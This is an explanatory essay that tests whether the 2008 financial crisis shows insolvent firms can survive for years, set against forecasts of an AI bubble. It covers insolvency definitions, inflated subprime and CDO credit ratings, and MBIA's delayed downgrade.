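# Does the 2008 financial crisis show that insolvent firms can persist for years?

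## Insolvency, forbearance and the question put to 2008

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 began with American mortgages and led to the deepest US recession since the 1930s. US house prices peaked in 2006 after rising steeply for about a decade. As prices fell, defaults rose among subprime borrowers, who had weak credit histories and in many cases now owed more than their homes were worth. *Waiting for the AI Bubble to Burst*, from the Washington economic think tank CEPR, attributes the bank failures that followed to these defaults. Lenders had sold most of these mortgages into pools, and investors around the world held bonds paid from the pools' income. In July 2007 the rating agencies, which grade how likely a debt is to be repaid, downgraded hundreds of those bonds within days. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns ran out of willing lenders, and JP Morgan bought it with help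 from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, a little over two years after house prices peaked.

People who forecast a collapse that has not arrived often appeal to the 2008 crisis. They argue, roughly, that many of the firms that fell that year had been insolvent for years, but their accounts carried bad loans at full value, the agencies kept their ratings high and their creditors preferred not to look. A company or sector that seems healthy today may be just as insolvent, they say, so a forecaster whose predicted date has passed was only early.

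People often cite 2008 when they argue over whether the boom in artificial intelligence will end in a crash. Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against subprime mortgages, defended his wager against AI companies in November 2025 with a picture of the actor who had played him in a film about 2008. Futurism's *Get Shorty* quotes the accompanying message, "It worked out. It will work out." The technology columnist Ed Zitron has called AI a bubble since March 2024, and The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) points to half a dozen times he thought it was about to burst. In *The OpenAI Bubble*, Zitron writes that the failure of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would be the Lehman Brothers of this boom. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, passes on a friend's report of commenters who insist that Zitron "isn't wrong, he's just early".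 They were defending his forecasts about what AI models can do, but the same defence could be made of his financial forecasts.

This kind of defence needs a limit on how early a forecaster may be, or no outcome could count against the forecast. Luu makes a similar complaint about Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which was close to certain from the start because the company expected to spend more than it earned. The history of 2008 could supply the missing limit, since a forecaster whose predicted collapse is three years late can cite it as a precedent only if insolvent firms lasted for years then, rather than months. Notes on the Crises (2026), a newsletter on financial policy, argues more broadly that commentators compare far too many new troubles to 2007–2009.

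### Two meanings of insolvency

The US Bankruptcy Code calls a company insolvent when its debts add up to more than all of its property "at a fair valuation", a condition known as balance-sheet insolvency. Fair value is the price an asset would bring in a sale today, not the value recorded in the owner's books. The full definition, reprinted in USLegal's *Insolvent (Bankruptcy) Law and Legal Definition*, excludes any property that the debtor has hidden or moved to cheat its creditors.

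A firm is cash-flow insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, whatever its assets are worth. American lawyers call this the "equitable test". An appeals court ruled in 1989 that failing to pay debts in the ordinary course does not by itself prove insolvency under the Bankruptcy Code's definition (Law Journal Newsletters, 2005). Under the federal debt-collection law, however, a debtor who generally does not pay debts as they fall due is presumed insolvent (FindLaw).

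A company's published balance sheet does not settle whether the company is balance-sheet insolvent. Most American companies prepare their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles, and the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) notes that these do not necessarily produce a fair valuation. Lord Walker likewise said in the UK Supreme Court's *BNY Corporate Trustee Services Limited and others v Neuberger Berman Europe Ltd* (2013) that a balance sheet that meets every requirement of British company law may still omit some contingent assets or debts.

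A hypothetical mortgage lender shows how much the two sets of figures can differ. It has lent home buyers $100 million, of which it borrowed $92 million. All its borrowers are still paying, but house prices have fallen, and anyone buying the loans today would expect many defaults and offer only $88 million.

| $ million | In the books | At fair value |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage loans | 100 | 88 |
| Debts | 92 | 92 |
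| Assets less debts | 8 | −4 |

At fair value the lender is insolvent by $4 million, but its accounts show a cushion of $8 million. It can also pay its bills. Its loans bring in 7% a year, or $7 million, and it pays $4.6 million in interest at 5% on its debts and $1.4 million in running costs, which leaves $1 million in cash. The lender can carry on like this until its own debts mature. Then it needs a rollover, a new loan to replace the old one, and a creditor who sees that $88 million of property backs $92 million of debt will probably refuse. If many creditors refuse at once, the lender faces a run and becomes cash-flow insolvent as well.

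The UK Supreme Court heard a similar case. Lehman Brothers set up Eurosail-UK 2007-3BL in 2007 to buy about £650 million of British mortgages, funded by notes sold to investors in pounds, dollars and euros. Lehman companies had also contracted to protect Eurosail against swings in exchange rates. That protection ended when they went bankrupt, and the pound then fell, which increased Eurosail's foreign debts when measured in pounds. Holders of one class of notes argued that its debts now exceeded its assets. Eurosail nevertheless kept paying the interest on every class in full, because low interest rates had left it with more income from its mortgages than it had to pay out. It won in all three courts. The last of the notes did not have to be repaid until 2045, and Eurosail's position by then would depend on currencies, interest rates and the British housing market, which nobody could forecast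 confidently.

### Forbearance and credit ratings

Forbearance means holding back from enforcing a rule or a claim against a weak firm. It may come from accounting rules, creditors or supervisors.

Accounting forbearance lets a firm keep an asset on its books above fair value, so the loss never reduces its reported equity. In the table, forbearance accounts for the whole difference between −4 and 8. The line between forbearance and ordinary bookkeeping is blurred. Standard American rules never required companies to mark buildings and equipment to market prices, as Valukas (2010) points out in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, his court-ordered investigation of Lehman's bankruptcy. Even when a bank revalues assets daily, it reports their value to the public only quarterly, and that figure can quickly become outdated in a falling market. Forbearance in the full sense starts when someone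 relaxes a rule, or applies it leniently, because strict treatment would make the firm fail.

Creditor forbearance is a lender's decision not to declare a default when it could. The lender may extend the loan, waive a condition the borrower has broken, or lend the borrower money to pay the interest. Lenders often have enough reason to do this out of self-interest, since a lender who enforces has to record a loss and may recover less than by waiting. Eurosail's contracts left room for forbearance, because even proven insolvency would have counted as a default only if the noteholders' trustee certified that it materially harmed their interests.

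Supervisory forbearance means that a regulator leaves a bank or similar institution open, or treats it as adequately funded, when the regulator's rules call for closure or fresh capital. This can last longer than a private creditor would wait, because depositors have little reason to leave when a government insures their deposits. Firms that stay insolvent or unprofitable for long periods, and depend on continued credit or official support, are called zombie firms.

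A credit rating is a published letter grade that gives an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower or a particular bond is to pay in full and on time. Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch issue most of them. The scale runs down from AAA, and many pension funds and insurers face restrictions on buying anything below the BBB band. A rating forecasts payment and does not value the borrower's assets, so an agency may have some justification for keeping a high grade on a debtor whose property has lost value, provided it expects the payments to continue. A slow downgrade is not forbearance, because agencies have no claim on the firm and no rule to enforce, but it can have much the same effect. A good grade encourages lenders to roll over a firm's debts, as the high grades on subprime mortgage bonds encouraged investors to keep buying them until 2007. A sudden downgrade can drive the same lenders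 away.

### Overvalued firms and insolvent ones

A firm is overvalued when the market prices it above what its future earnings justify, which can happen even if it has no debt. If a debt-free company has a market value of $50 billion and its share price drops by four fifths, its shareholders are $40 billion poorer, but the company is as solvent as before. Advisor Perspectives (2026) makes this distinction between the share boom of the late 1990s, when companies without profits and sometimes without revenue sold stock to the public, and the bubble that burst in 2008, which grew out of companies borrowing and banks lending too much. Losses in a share bubble fall mainly on the owners, while those in a credit bubble reach lenders, who have debts of their own. An overvalued company that depends on selling new shares can also become insolvent, because a collapse in its share price may leave it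 unable to pay its bills.

Burry's complaint about AI companies shows how easily overvaluation can be confused with insolvency. According to Fortune (2025), he claims that many of them now spread the cost of their computing equipment over as many as six years instead of about three. For a $60,000 server, that halves the yearly charge from $20,000 to $10,000 and raises reported profit by the difference. If the machines wear out sooner, the profits are overstated and the shares may well be overvalued, but solvency is at issue only for a company that borrowed heavily to buy them. A favourite saying among investors, that markets can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent, causes the same confusion. The earliest printed use that Ritholtz (2019) found, in *Assume Nothing; Question Everything; Verify All*, was a 1993 column by the economist Gary Shilling, and he found no evidence for the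 usual attribution to John Maynard Keynes. The saying refers to the solvency of an investor who bets against the market, so it does not support the idea that bankrupt firms survive for years.

The difference matters most for the years before 2007. Buyers in 2005 would have paid close to face value for most subprime bonds. A bank that owned them was therefore solvent at fair value, even if someone who foresaw the defaults would have thought the bonds overvalued. Calling such a bank already insolvent because the loans were bound to fail measures its assets by what they would eventually pay, which nobody could observe in 2005. By that measure, any firm would be insolvent from the day it bought something that later lost enough money.

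When American courts decide whether a company was insolvent on a past date, Valukas explains, they value its assets as of that date, regardless of what the assets later turned out to be worth. They may take account of facts that existed then but that the market did not know, such as a fraud, because an informed buyer would have paid less. By that standard a concealed loss counts from the day it arose, but a fall in house prices in 2007 cannot make a firm insolvent in 2005.

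### Three dates for each firm

Three dates are enough to test the claim for any one firm. The loss date is when its assets fell below its debts at fair value. The recognition date is when its accounts or ratings first showed serious weakness, such as through a large write-down or the loss of a top rating. The end date is when the firm failed, was rescued or recovered. The time from loss to end is how long it survived while insolvent, and the time from loss to recognition is how long outsiders who relied on its accounts and ratings could have missed the insolvency.

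The claim about 2008 needs both spans to last years. A bank that stays open for a decade after everyone learns it is insolvent is good evidence of what official support can do, but it does not support a forecaster's claim that a healthy-looking company is secretly insolvent. Some firms may have no loss date at all, because a run can bring down a company whose assets were worth more than its debts until it had to sell them quickly.

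Court filings and press announcements give the end date, and published accounts and rating notices give the recognition date. No document records the loss date, so someone has to estimate it. Zuch and Finkel (2019), in *Determining Insolvency in Preference and Fraudulent Conveyance Actions*, explain that lawyers must often establish whether a company was insolvent at a particular moment before its bankruptcy filing, because the answer may decide whether creditors can recover a payment it made then. The Code does not define "fair valuation", and such cases frequently turn into what Richards, Layton & Finger call a "battle of the experts". Small disagreements can decide the outcome. The invented lender is solvent if its loans would fetch $93 million and insolvent if they would fetch $91 million, and two competent appraisers of loans that rarely change hands could easily differ by more than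 $2 million. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), in *September 2008*, reports that three days before Lehman's bankruptcy, experts from the largest American banks could not agree on whether it was solvent.

Market prices are less open to argument, but they need careful interpretation. CIT Group, an American commercial lender, filed for bankruptcy on 1 November 2009. Valukas notes that its insolvency was common knowledge by then, yet its shares had still traded above $1 two days earlier. Shareholders cannot lose more than they paid, so a share in a bankrupt company keeps some value as long as there is a remote chance of recovery. Bond prices are a useful check, because when a company's bonds trade well below face value, their holders doubt that its assets will cover its debts. Valukas's financial advisers therefore used both share and bond prices.

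When evidence exists only for a later date, courts sometimes infer that a company was already insolvent before then, a method lawyers call retrojection. A company that was insolvent in April may count as insolvent in March too, if there is proof that its finances did not change materially in between. That condition limits how far back anyone can date a firm's insolvency in 2007 or 2008, when the prices of mortgage assets could move a long way in a few weeks. Any estimate of the date is therefore a range. The earliest date in the range most favours the claim that insolvent firms can persist for years, so a firm that lasted only months even from that date does not support the claim, despite the uncertainty about its true value.

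## Why the ratings of subprime mortgage securities stayed high

Many of the banks, insurers and pension funds that owned subprime mortgage bonds relied on credit ratings instead of examining the loans. When these owners recognized losses depended partly on when the rating agencies downgraded the bonds. The agencies downgraded relatively few before July 2007, although S&P had decided a year earlier that new subprime bonds needed much more protection against losses than it had been requiring.

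### How mortgages became AAA bonds

To sell mortgages as bonds, a bank puts several thousand of them into a trust, which sells bonds in layers called tranches. Borrowers' payments go to the tranches from the top down, and losses reach them from the bottom up. The lowest layer, the equity tranche, usually has no rating. The rating agency has to decide how large the layers beneath the top tranche must be before that tranche deserves AAA. Historically, AAA investments had an expected loss of less than 0.05%, compared with about 1% for BBB.

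Much of what outsiders know about the rating process comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a memorandum and 100 exhibits that Senators Carl Levin and Tom Coburn released for a hearing. The seller sent the rating agency data on the loans, such as the borrowers' credit scores and the size of each loan relative to the value of the house. An analyst ran the data through a model of past mortgages, which estimated how many loans would fail and how much protection each tranche needed. Analysts and bankers often negotiated over the details before a committee voted. The seller preferred less protection because it could then sell more of the pool as AAA bonds, on which investors accept lower interest.

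Suppose a $100 million pool has $20 million of protection below its AAA tranche. If 30% of the loans default and the trust loses half of what each defaulter owed, the pool loses 15%, or $15 million.

| Tranche | Size ($ million) | Loss | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| AA | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| BBB | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Equity (unrated) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The AAA holders lose nothing, and would still lose nothing if 40% of the borrowers defaulted. An AAA share of 80% was ordinary. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) reports an average of 82.4% for the subprime pools in its sample. Real deals had some further protection because borrowers paid more interest than the bondholders received. Some tranches also got their rating because a bond insurer, such as MBIA, promised to cover any loss.

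Banks also bought the lower tranches of many pools, put them into a new trust and cut that into tranches too, producing a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Suppose a CDO holds the $4 million BBB tranche from each of 100 pools like the one above and sells AAA bonds against 75% of the total. With a 50% loss on each default, the BBB tranches lose nothing unless more than 8% of borrowers default. At 10% they have lost a quarter of their value, which uses up all the protection below the CDO's AAA bonds. At 16% they are worthless. If 30% default, the CDO's AAA holders lose everything, while the AAA holders of the original pools get all their money back.

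The CDO's top grade made sense only if the pools were unlikely to fail together. If 10 of the 100 pools had failed, the CDO would have lost a tenth of its assets, a loss its lower tranches could have absorbed. But a nationwide fall in house prices hit all the pools at once. The mortgage CDOs that Griffin and Tang (2009) studied in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* held assets with an average grade of A−, so many were safer than this example. Even so, across CDOs of every kind in their data, 84% of rated bonds by value were AAA at issue, compared with 12% of corporate bonds.

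### Fees, shopping and market share

The agencies use an issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a bond pays the agency that rates it. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for ratings, mainly through subscriptions. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, compared the issuer-pays model to a court case in which one of the parties pays the judge's salary.

At the height of the market an agency charged between $50,000 and more than $1 million to rate a mortgage deal or a CDO. The combined revenue of Moody's, S&P and Fitch rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and Levin attributed most of the increase to complex securities. At S&P, the department that rated pools and tranches brought in $184 million in 2002 and $561 million in 2007, nearly half of the firm's revenue from ratings. These figures give an idea of how much an agency stood to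 lose if the banks took their business elsewhere. The growth does not prove that anyone sold a rating, since the volume of work was growing as well. S&P rated about 700 mortgage deals in 2002 and more than 1,600 in 2006.

The banks could easily shop for ratings by approaching several agencies and hiring the one that offered the best grade. Moody's chief credit officer told the subcommittee's staff that this was commonplace. Griffin and Tang explain that CDO sellers had a further advantage because the agencies gave away their rating software, so a bank could estimate the rating before it applied. If it then disagreed with the analyst, it could pay a small fee to break the contract and turn to a rival.

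The statistical evidence on ratings shopping is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that CDO tranches rated by a single agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if sellers picked the most generous agency and used only its rating. Ashcraft and colleagues found a similar pattern among subprime mortgage deals with one rating, but at least two agencies had rated the senior tranches in more than 99% of the deals they studied. Griffin and Tang saw no clear difference between CDOs with one rating and those with several once they allowed for the year of issue. Shopping may still have done harm that these comparisons would miss, because the threat of losing the next deal could lead every agency to loosen its standards.

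Some employees described that threat in emails. In May 2004 an S&P employee reported losing a large deal to Moody's because S&P had required a much bigger cushion, and wanted the problem fixed before the next deal. In March 2005 another complained that a better model could have come out months earlier if staff had not needed to "massage" the figures for subprime and Alt-A loans to protect market share. (Alt-A loans ranked between prime and subprime, and many required little proof of income.) Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, recalled similar delays in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010). He argued that an updated model, which the firm never fully adopted, would have required cushions so large that the worst deals would have become unprofitable.

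Investigators picked these quotations from millions of pages, so they may not be typical. In June 2005 one S&P employee warned colleagues that bending the criteria to win a deal put the whole firm at risk. Levin also had to qualify one of his own exhibits, in which a Merrill Lynch banker accepted a higher fee and hoped for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". The subcommittee received a longer version of the exchange the day before the hearing, in which Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of the fee.

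### Old deals, thin staff and required grades

When S&P and Moody's tightened their models for subprime bonds, they did not apply the new versions to bonds they had already rated. S&P's revised model, introduced in July 2006, required 40% more protection for BBB bonds. S&P had also rewritten its CDO model in the summer of 2005, but held it back for more than a year while its staff argued about how to treat existing deals. Levin concluded that the firm expected a wave of downgrades that would disrupt the CDO market and its own profits. Some sellers asked for the old rules even on deals they had not finished. In May 2007 Morgan Stanley sent Moody's a list of transactions and thanked an analyst for agreeing to rate them by the earlier method.

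In April 2006, S&P announced tougher requirements for mortgage pools with "piggyback" loans, second mortgages that stand in for part of the down payment, but it left existing ratings unchanged. According to *How Rating Firms' Calls Fueled Subprime Mess*, a newspaper investigation, S&P had found that, among 639,981 loans from 2002, those with piggybacks were 43% more likely to default. S&P said it kept the existing ratings because it wanted to keep monitoring how the underlying loans performed. That was reasonable for bonds from 2002 or 2003, whose borrowers had gained from several years of rising house prices, but much less so for bonds from early 2006, whose borrowers had not.

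S&P also had too few people to monitor the loans. In December 2006, nearly 1,000 of its deals had data more than a month out of date. In February 2007, an employee passed on a colleague's view that the ratings would not hold through the year, and added that the team lacked the resources for its current work. According to an internal estimate that April, the mortgage surveillance group was seven people short. S&P could have afforded to hire them, since it earned more than $1 billion a year from ratings. The rating agencies' operating margins averaged 53% between 2000 and 2007.

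Investors had little reason to demand stricter grades. American rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds and restricted some pension funds to investment-grade bonds, those rated BBB− or higher. Subprime AAA bonds paid more interest than safer bonds with the same grade, so a fund manager whose mandate specified only the grade could earn more by buying them. The subcommittee listed the demand these rules created for high grades as one cause of inflated ratings. The rules also made downgrades more damaging, because some holders had to sell as soon as a bond fell below the required grade.

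### How inflated the ratings were

Griffin and Tang measured the inflation by comparing an agency's grades with the output of its own model. For a CDO, the agency first sets D, the probability of failure that it will tolerate at AAA. Fitch's limit over seven years was 0.08%. A simulation then produces a range of possible losses on the CDO's assets, and the analyst finds the loss rate L that satisfies

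Pr(loss > L) = D.

The AAA tranche can make up at most 1 − L of the CDO. If L is 30%, the seller can issue up to 70% of the CDO as AAA bonds.

One of the three big rating agencies supplied records on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Its model allowed an average of 63.4% of each deal to be rated AAA, but the agency used its judgement to raise this by 12.1 percentage points, to 75.5%. It added 26.8 points in the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the smallest AAA share, 42.6%, and almost nothing in the fifth where the model allowed the largest. The manager's experience, insurance and other features that agencies say they consider explained very little of these additions. The CDOs with the largest additions were later downgraded more.

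The agency also departed from its published limit on D. Of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007, 1.4% met its AAA standard, while more than 90% met only its AA standard. Griffin and Tang calculated that, without the additions and the looser limit, the AAA tranches would on average have received BBB, and the 916 CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less. They could not see everything the rating committees considered, so some of the additions may have had reasons missing from the data.

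The additions cannot be the main reason mortgage CDOs collapsed. Mortgage CDOs received an average of 8.1 points, about half the 16.0 points given to CDOs of corporate loans. Yet by July 2009 the agencies had downgraded 78.6% of the AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs, compared with 30.0% for CDOs of corporate loans. The larger errors were probably in the model's inputs, such as the ratings of the mortgage tranches inside each CDO and the likelihood that those tranches would fail together.

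Ashcraft and colleagues studied 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals containing 12.1 million loans, nearly 90% of such deals issued from 2001 to 2007. For each half-year, they estimated the risk of new loans using only data the agencies could have had at the time, and compared it with the cushion below AAA. Relative to the risk of the loans, the cushion grew between 2001 and the end of 2004, then shrank from early 2005 to mid-2007 by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 for Alt-A. The actual cushions hardly changed in that second period, but the loans became much riskier. About half of the relative decline came from slowing house prices, which should have prompted the agencies to ask for more protection.

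Ashcraft and colleagues consider their evidence on the agencies' motives inconclusive. Rating standards slipped just as the number of new deals peaked, as one would expect if fees had influenced the grades. But the agencies may have been slow to learn, since the loans of 2003 to 2005 had few early defaults. The grades also contained information about risk, because pools with larger cushions against losses generally had more defaults. Deals with many loans made without proper proof of income did worse than their grades implied in every year, including years that the crisis barely touched.

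### From private doubts to public downgrades

S&P's staff had serious doubts about subprime lending by the second half of 2006. In August one employee wrote of "rampant appraisal and underwriting fraud", and in October another expected things to "get mighty ugly next year". Neither S&P nor Moody's adjusted its model for fraud. However, Moody's later told the Senate that it had repeatedly commented in public on falling lending standards, and had raised its loss expectations for subprime pools by about 30% between 2003 and 2006.

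Lenders began to fail in December 2006, according to the subcommittee's final report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (April 2011). In January 2007 the ABX index, which tracks the price of insurance against default on baskets of subprime bonds, began to fall. By March the decline was public knowledge, but the agencies kept issuing high ratings. In April S&P and Moody's gave AAA ratings to the top four tranches of the CDO Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, although an S&P analyst had told colleagues that Vertical's deals were "likely not to perform". S&P issued more than 1,500 new mortgage ratings in the first week of July.

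Days later S&P downgraded 612 subprime bonds with an original value of $7.3 billion, and Moody's downgraded 399 worth $5.2 billion. In October Moody's began to downgrade CDOs daily, including Vertical, which had received its AAA ratings six months earlier. On 30 January 2008 S&P cut the ratings of more than 6,300 subprime bonds and 1,900 CDO securities. The top tranches mostly kept their ratings longer than the lower ones, but Benmelech and Dlugosz counted more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities in 2007 and 2008. By February 2010, 93% of the AAA subprime bonds issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007 had been downgraded to junk (below investment grade).

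The first mass downgrades came about two years after S&P shelved a CDO model in 2005, a year after it revised its subprime model, and six months after the ABX first fell. Two years is the longest delay that these records support. Subprime bonds still sold near face value for most of that time, so a generous rating did not yet mean that the bond's owner was insolvent. Anyone who watched prices could see the trouble from early 2007, before the agencies acted.

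The order of events suggests that the July downgrades played a smaller role in the crisis than Levin thought. He chose them as its immediate trigger, and Banker & Tradesman reported that the subcommittee's staff reached the same conclusion in 2011. But lenders were failing and prices were falling months earlier, so the downgrades did not create the losses. They did force some investors to sell and left banks with bonds that hardly anyone would buy. Downgrading a firm could do even more damage, as it did to AIG, a large insurer, in September 2008.

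### Bad models and small final losses

Fees were probably not the only reason for the high grades, because the agencies did not correct them quickly once the fees stopped. Banks issued far fewer subprime and Alt-A deals in the second half of 2007 and none by 2008. The agencies were still finding grades that were too high in 2008 and 2009, and the agency in Griffin and Tang's study kept judging its older CDOs by the looser limit until at least September 2008, when that part of the data ends. Some commercial motives remained, since the banks were still customers for other ratings and a downgrade meant admitting a mistake. But an agency that knew the true risk would have had little to gain from downgrading the same bonds repeatedly.

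The rating agencies had little data on the newer high-risk loans. Their models relied heavily on traditional 30-year mortgages, of which 1 to 2% defaulted. S&P's president later said that the firm had allowed for some fall in house prices, but not for such a steep one. Critics of the ratings also underestimated the risk. In August 2007 an email at Moody's included research by the bank UBS on 111 CDOs built from lower mortgage tranches. UBS called the ratings "perhaps the biggest credit risk management failure ever", but still put the expected loss on the senior AAA tranches at 1%.

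The AAA tranches of the mortgage pools themselves did far better than the downgrades suggested. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) added up the losses through 2013 on mortgage securities that had no government guarantee. AAA securities lost 2.3% on average, and the subprime ones lost less. That average is still many times the 0.05% that investors associated with AAA, so the grades were too high even by this measure. But the losses were much smaller than in the worst CDOs, as the example pool suggests. A bond can also deserve a junk grade even if its holders lose only a few cents on the dollar, because S&P grades the likelihood of any default, not the size of the loss.

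Market prices were much lower than these results would justify. In October 2009 the ABX index for AAA bonds from deals of late 2006 and early 2007 stood at 34% of face value. A heavily indebted firm that owned many such bonds was insolvent at fair value, regardless of what the trusts later paid. If it could have held the bonds for several more years without new borrowing, it might have repaid its debts in full. How long some firms were insolvent therefore depends on the measure used, and judged by the bonds' eventual payments, this firm might never have been insolvent.

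### Settlements and private ratings

In February 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the US Department of Justice, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its mortgage and CDO ratings, more than its entire ratings revenue in 2007. S&P acknowledged that concern for its business with issuers had influenced when it updated its CDO model. Moody's settled for nearly $864 million in January 2017 and acknowledged that it had not always followed its published standards. Issuers still pay the agencies that rate their securities. In May 2010, the Senate voted for a board that would choose which agency rated each deal, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea.

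Recent research on inflated ratings concerns American life insurers. State regulators require insurers to hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings. A reform proposed in 2017 and in force since 2021 replaced six broad grades with about twenty narrow ones, so a slightly better rating can now save an insurer money. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek 2026) examines private letter ratings, which go only to the party that pays for them. Life insurers' holdings of bonds with such ratings grew about tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025, with the most growth at the insurers that the reform hit hardest.

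Drexler and Polacek compared privately and publicly rated bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. At the same grade, the privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest, equal to about three steps on the rating scale. Part of the extra interest compensated buyers for bonds that are hard to resell, and the rest reflected more frequent defaults. Among investment-grade bonds, 0.43% of those with private ratings defaulted each year, against 0.09% of those with public ones. Among bonds that paid similar interest, the gap in defaults almost disappeared, so buyers seem to have known the risk and priced it correctly. In *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found inflated private grades even among bonds from the same issuer, and concluded that these grades had undone much of the reform's apparent effect.

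In this market the investor chooses the rating and often pays for it, so a rule that rewards high grades can be enough to inflate ratings, even without an issuer who pays. The inflated grades hide losses from regulators more than from lenders and buyers. Regulators may let an insurer operate with too little capital for years while its bonds trade at realistic prices. In early 2007, subprime bonds had the same gap between prices and grades, but it lasted only about six months.

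Researchers at Columbia Business School reported in June 2026 that private ratings systematically understate risk, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). They estimated that these ratings were two to three steps too high and that credit losses were about twice as likely as on publicly rated securities, according to Private Equity Wire. The rating agency KBRA disputed the findings, Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* reported. A few years earlier, the national association of insurance regulators had compared its own grades for 109 securities with later private ratings, which were three steps higher on average. It retracted the comparison after the industry objected, according to The Royal Gazette. Since January 2026, the association has been able to override a private rating that differs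 from its own analysis by more than three steps.

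## MBIA, a bond insurer challenged in 2002 and downgraded in 2008

Owners of the mortgage bonds that MBIA guaranteed relied on the insurer's own AAA rating. In December 2002 the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman published *Is MBIA Triple A?*, a report arguing that MBIA did not deserve that rating. Moody's and S&P downgraded MBIA in June 2008, five and a half years later. If MBIA was already insolvent when Ackman wrote, the delay would strongly support the claim that insolvent firms can persist unnoticed for years.

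### What a bond insurer sells

A bond insurer promises investors that it will pay a bond's interest and principal if the borrower does not. Suppose a city would pay 5% interest on a $100 million bond, while a AAA borrower would pay 4.7%. A guarantee from a AAA insurer saves the city $300,000 a year, so the insurer can charge a premium worth somewhat less than those savings. MBIA often collected the whole premium at the start. It began insuring municipal bonds in 1974, and in the early 1990s the industry also began insuring securities backed by mortgages, credit card debts and company loans. *Bond insurance*, by the Federal Reserve official Parkinson (2008), reports that by September 2007 nine American companies insured about $2.5 trillion of securities, including more than half of all US municipal bonds.

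A guarantee is worth little if the insurer's rating is no better than the borrower's. New York's insurance superintendent told Congress that losing the AAA rating "essentially cripples" an insurer and puts it into run-off (Dinallo, 2008, *Testimony of the New York State Insurance Department*), where it sells no new policies but keeps collecting premiums and paying claims until the last policy expires. A downgrade can therefore stop a bond insurer from selling new policies while it is still solvent.

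### Ackman's argument in 2002

Ackman's argument, as the journalist Bethany McLean retold it in a 2005 Fortune article, began with MBIA's leverage. When he looked at the company in 2002, it had $764 billion of guarantees outstanding and $5.5 billion of equity, a ratio of 139 to 1. Losses of 0.72% on the guarantees would have used up all the equity. MBIA could reply that its equity was ample, because over three decades it had guaranteed more than $1.8 trillion of payments and lost $586 million, or about 0.03%. The disagreement was largely about whether that record, built mainly on city and state bonds, could predict losses on the newer guarantees.

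An insurer that expects no losses sets little aside for them. According to ThinkAdvisor's *MBIA Targeted by Hedge Fund Manager Gotham* (2002), Ackman also argued that MBIA had lost more than it disclosed. One of his examples was AHERF, a Pennsylvania hospital chain that went bankrupt in July 1998. MBIA had guaranteed $256 million of AHERF's bonds. Its general reserve, for losses not yet tied to a particular bond, held about $75 million. MBIA's own monitoring staff recommended a reserve of $95 million to $100 million for AHERF alone. The day after that recommendation, MBIA announced that the $75 million would be enough.

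The expected loss soon reached $170 million, and MBIA persuaded three reinsurers, companies that insure insurers, to cover it after it had happened. In return, MBIA gave them $296 million of premiums on other business. The SEC (2007), which regulates US securities markets, later called the deal a sham. In its view, the reinsurers had in effect lent MBIA the money, and the premiums were the repayment. MBIA also had a secret oral agreement with one reinsurer to take back nearly all the risk on the business it had passed to that reinsurer. The deal let MBIA report a profit for the quarter instead of the first quarterly loss in its history.

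Ackman also criticised MBIA's guarantees of CDOs. MBIA sold many of these as credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a debt defaults, through a separate company called LaCrosse because the law restricted insurers' dealings in swaps. He also worried about $8.6 billion of debt in off-balance-sheet vehicles. He suspected MBIA of using them to lend to struggling borrowers to avoid reporting their defaults. MBIA denied this, and Ackman could not prove it. MBIA later moved the vehicles onto its balance sheet, as he had expected, but the rating agencies still left their debt out of their calculations. Including it would have put MBIA's parent company far over the agencies' own debt limit for AAA.

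### The years between

MBIA called the analysis "patently false" about half an hour after Ackman posted it. Its chairman, Jay Brown, dismissed the report as a "negative advocacy piece" by an investor who would profit if MBIA's shares fell, according to *MBIA and S&P join war of words with Gotham*. Ackman had disclosed this position on the report's first page. At MBIA's request, the office of Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, investigated whether Ackman's fund, Gotham Partners, had manipulated the market. Ackman gave evidence for six days and spent more than $2 million on lawyers, but Spitzer's office never filed charges. Gotham was closing because of trouble with another investment, so sceptics could suggest that he had published the report to rescue his fund.

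The large rating agencies reaffirmed MBIA's AAA rating. They had a commercial interest in bond insurance because both the insurers and the sellers of insured bonds paid them for ratings. A former S&P executive said bond insurance had accounted for about half the revenue of the firm's municipal finance division in his time there. Egan-Jones, a small agency that took no fees from the companies it rated, rated MBIA several notches below AAA.

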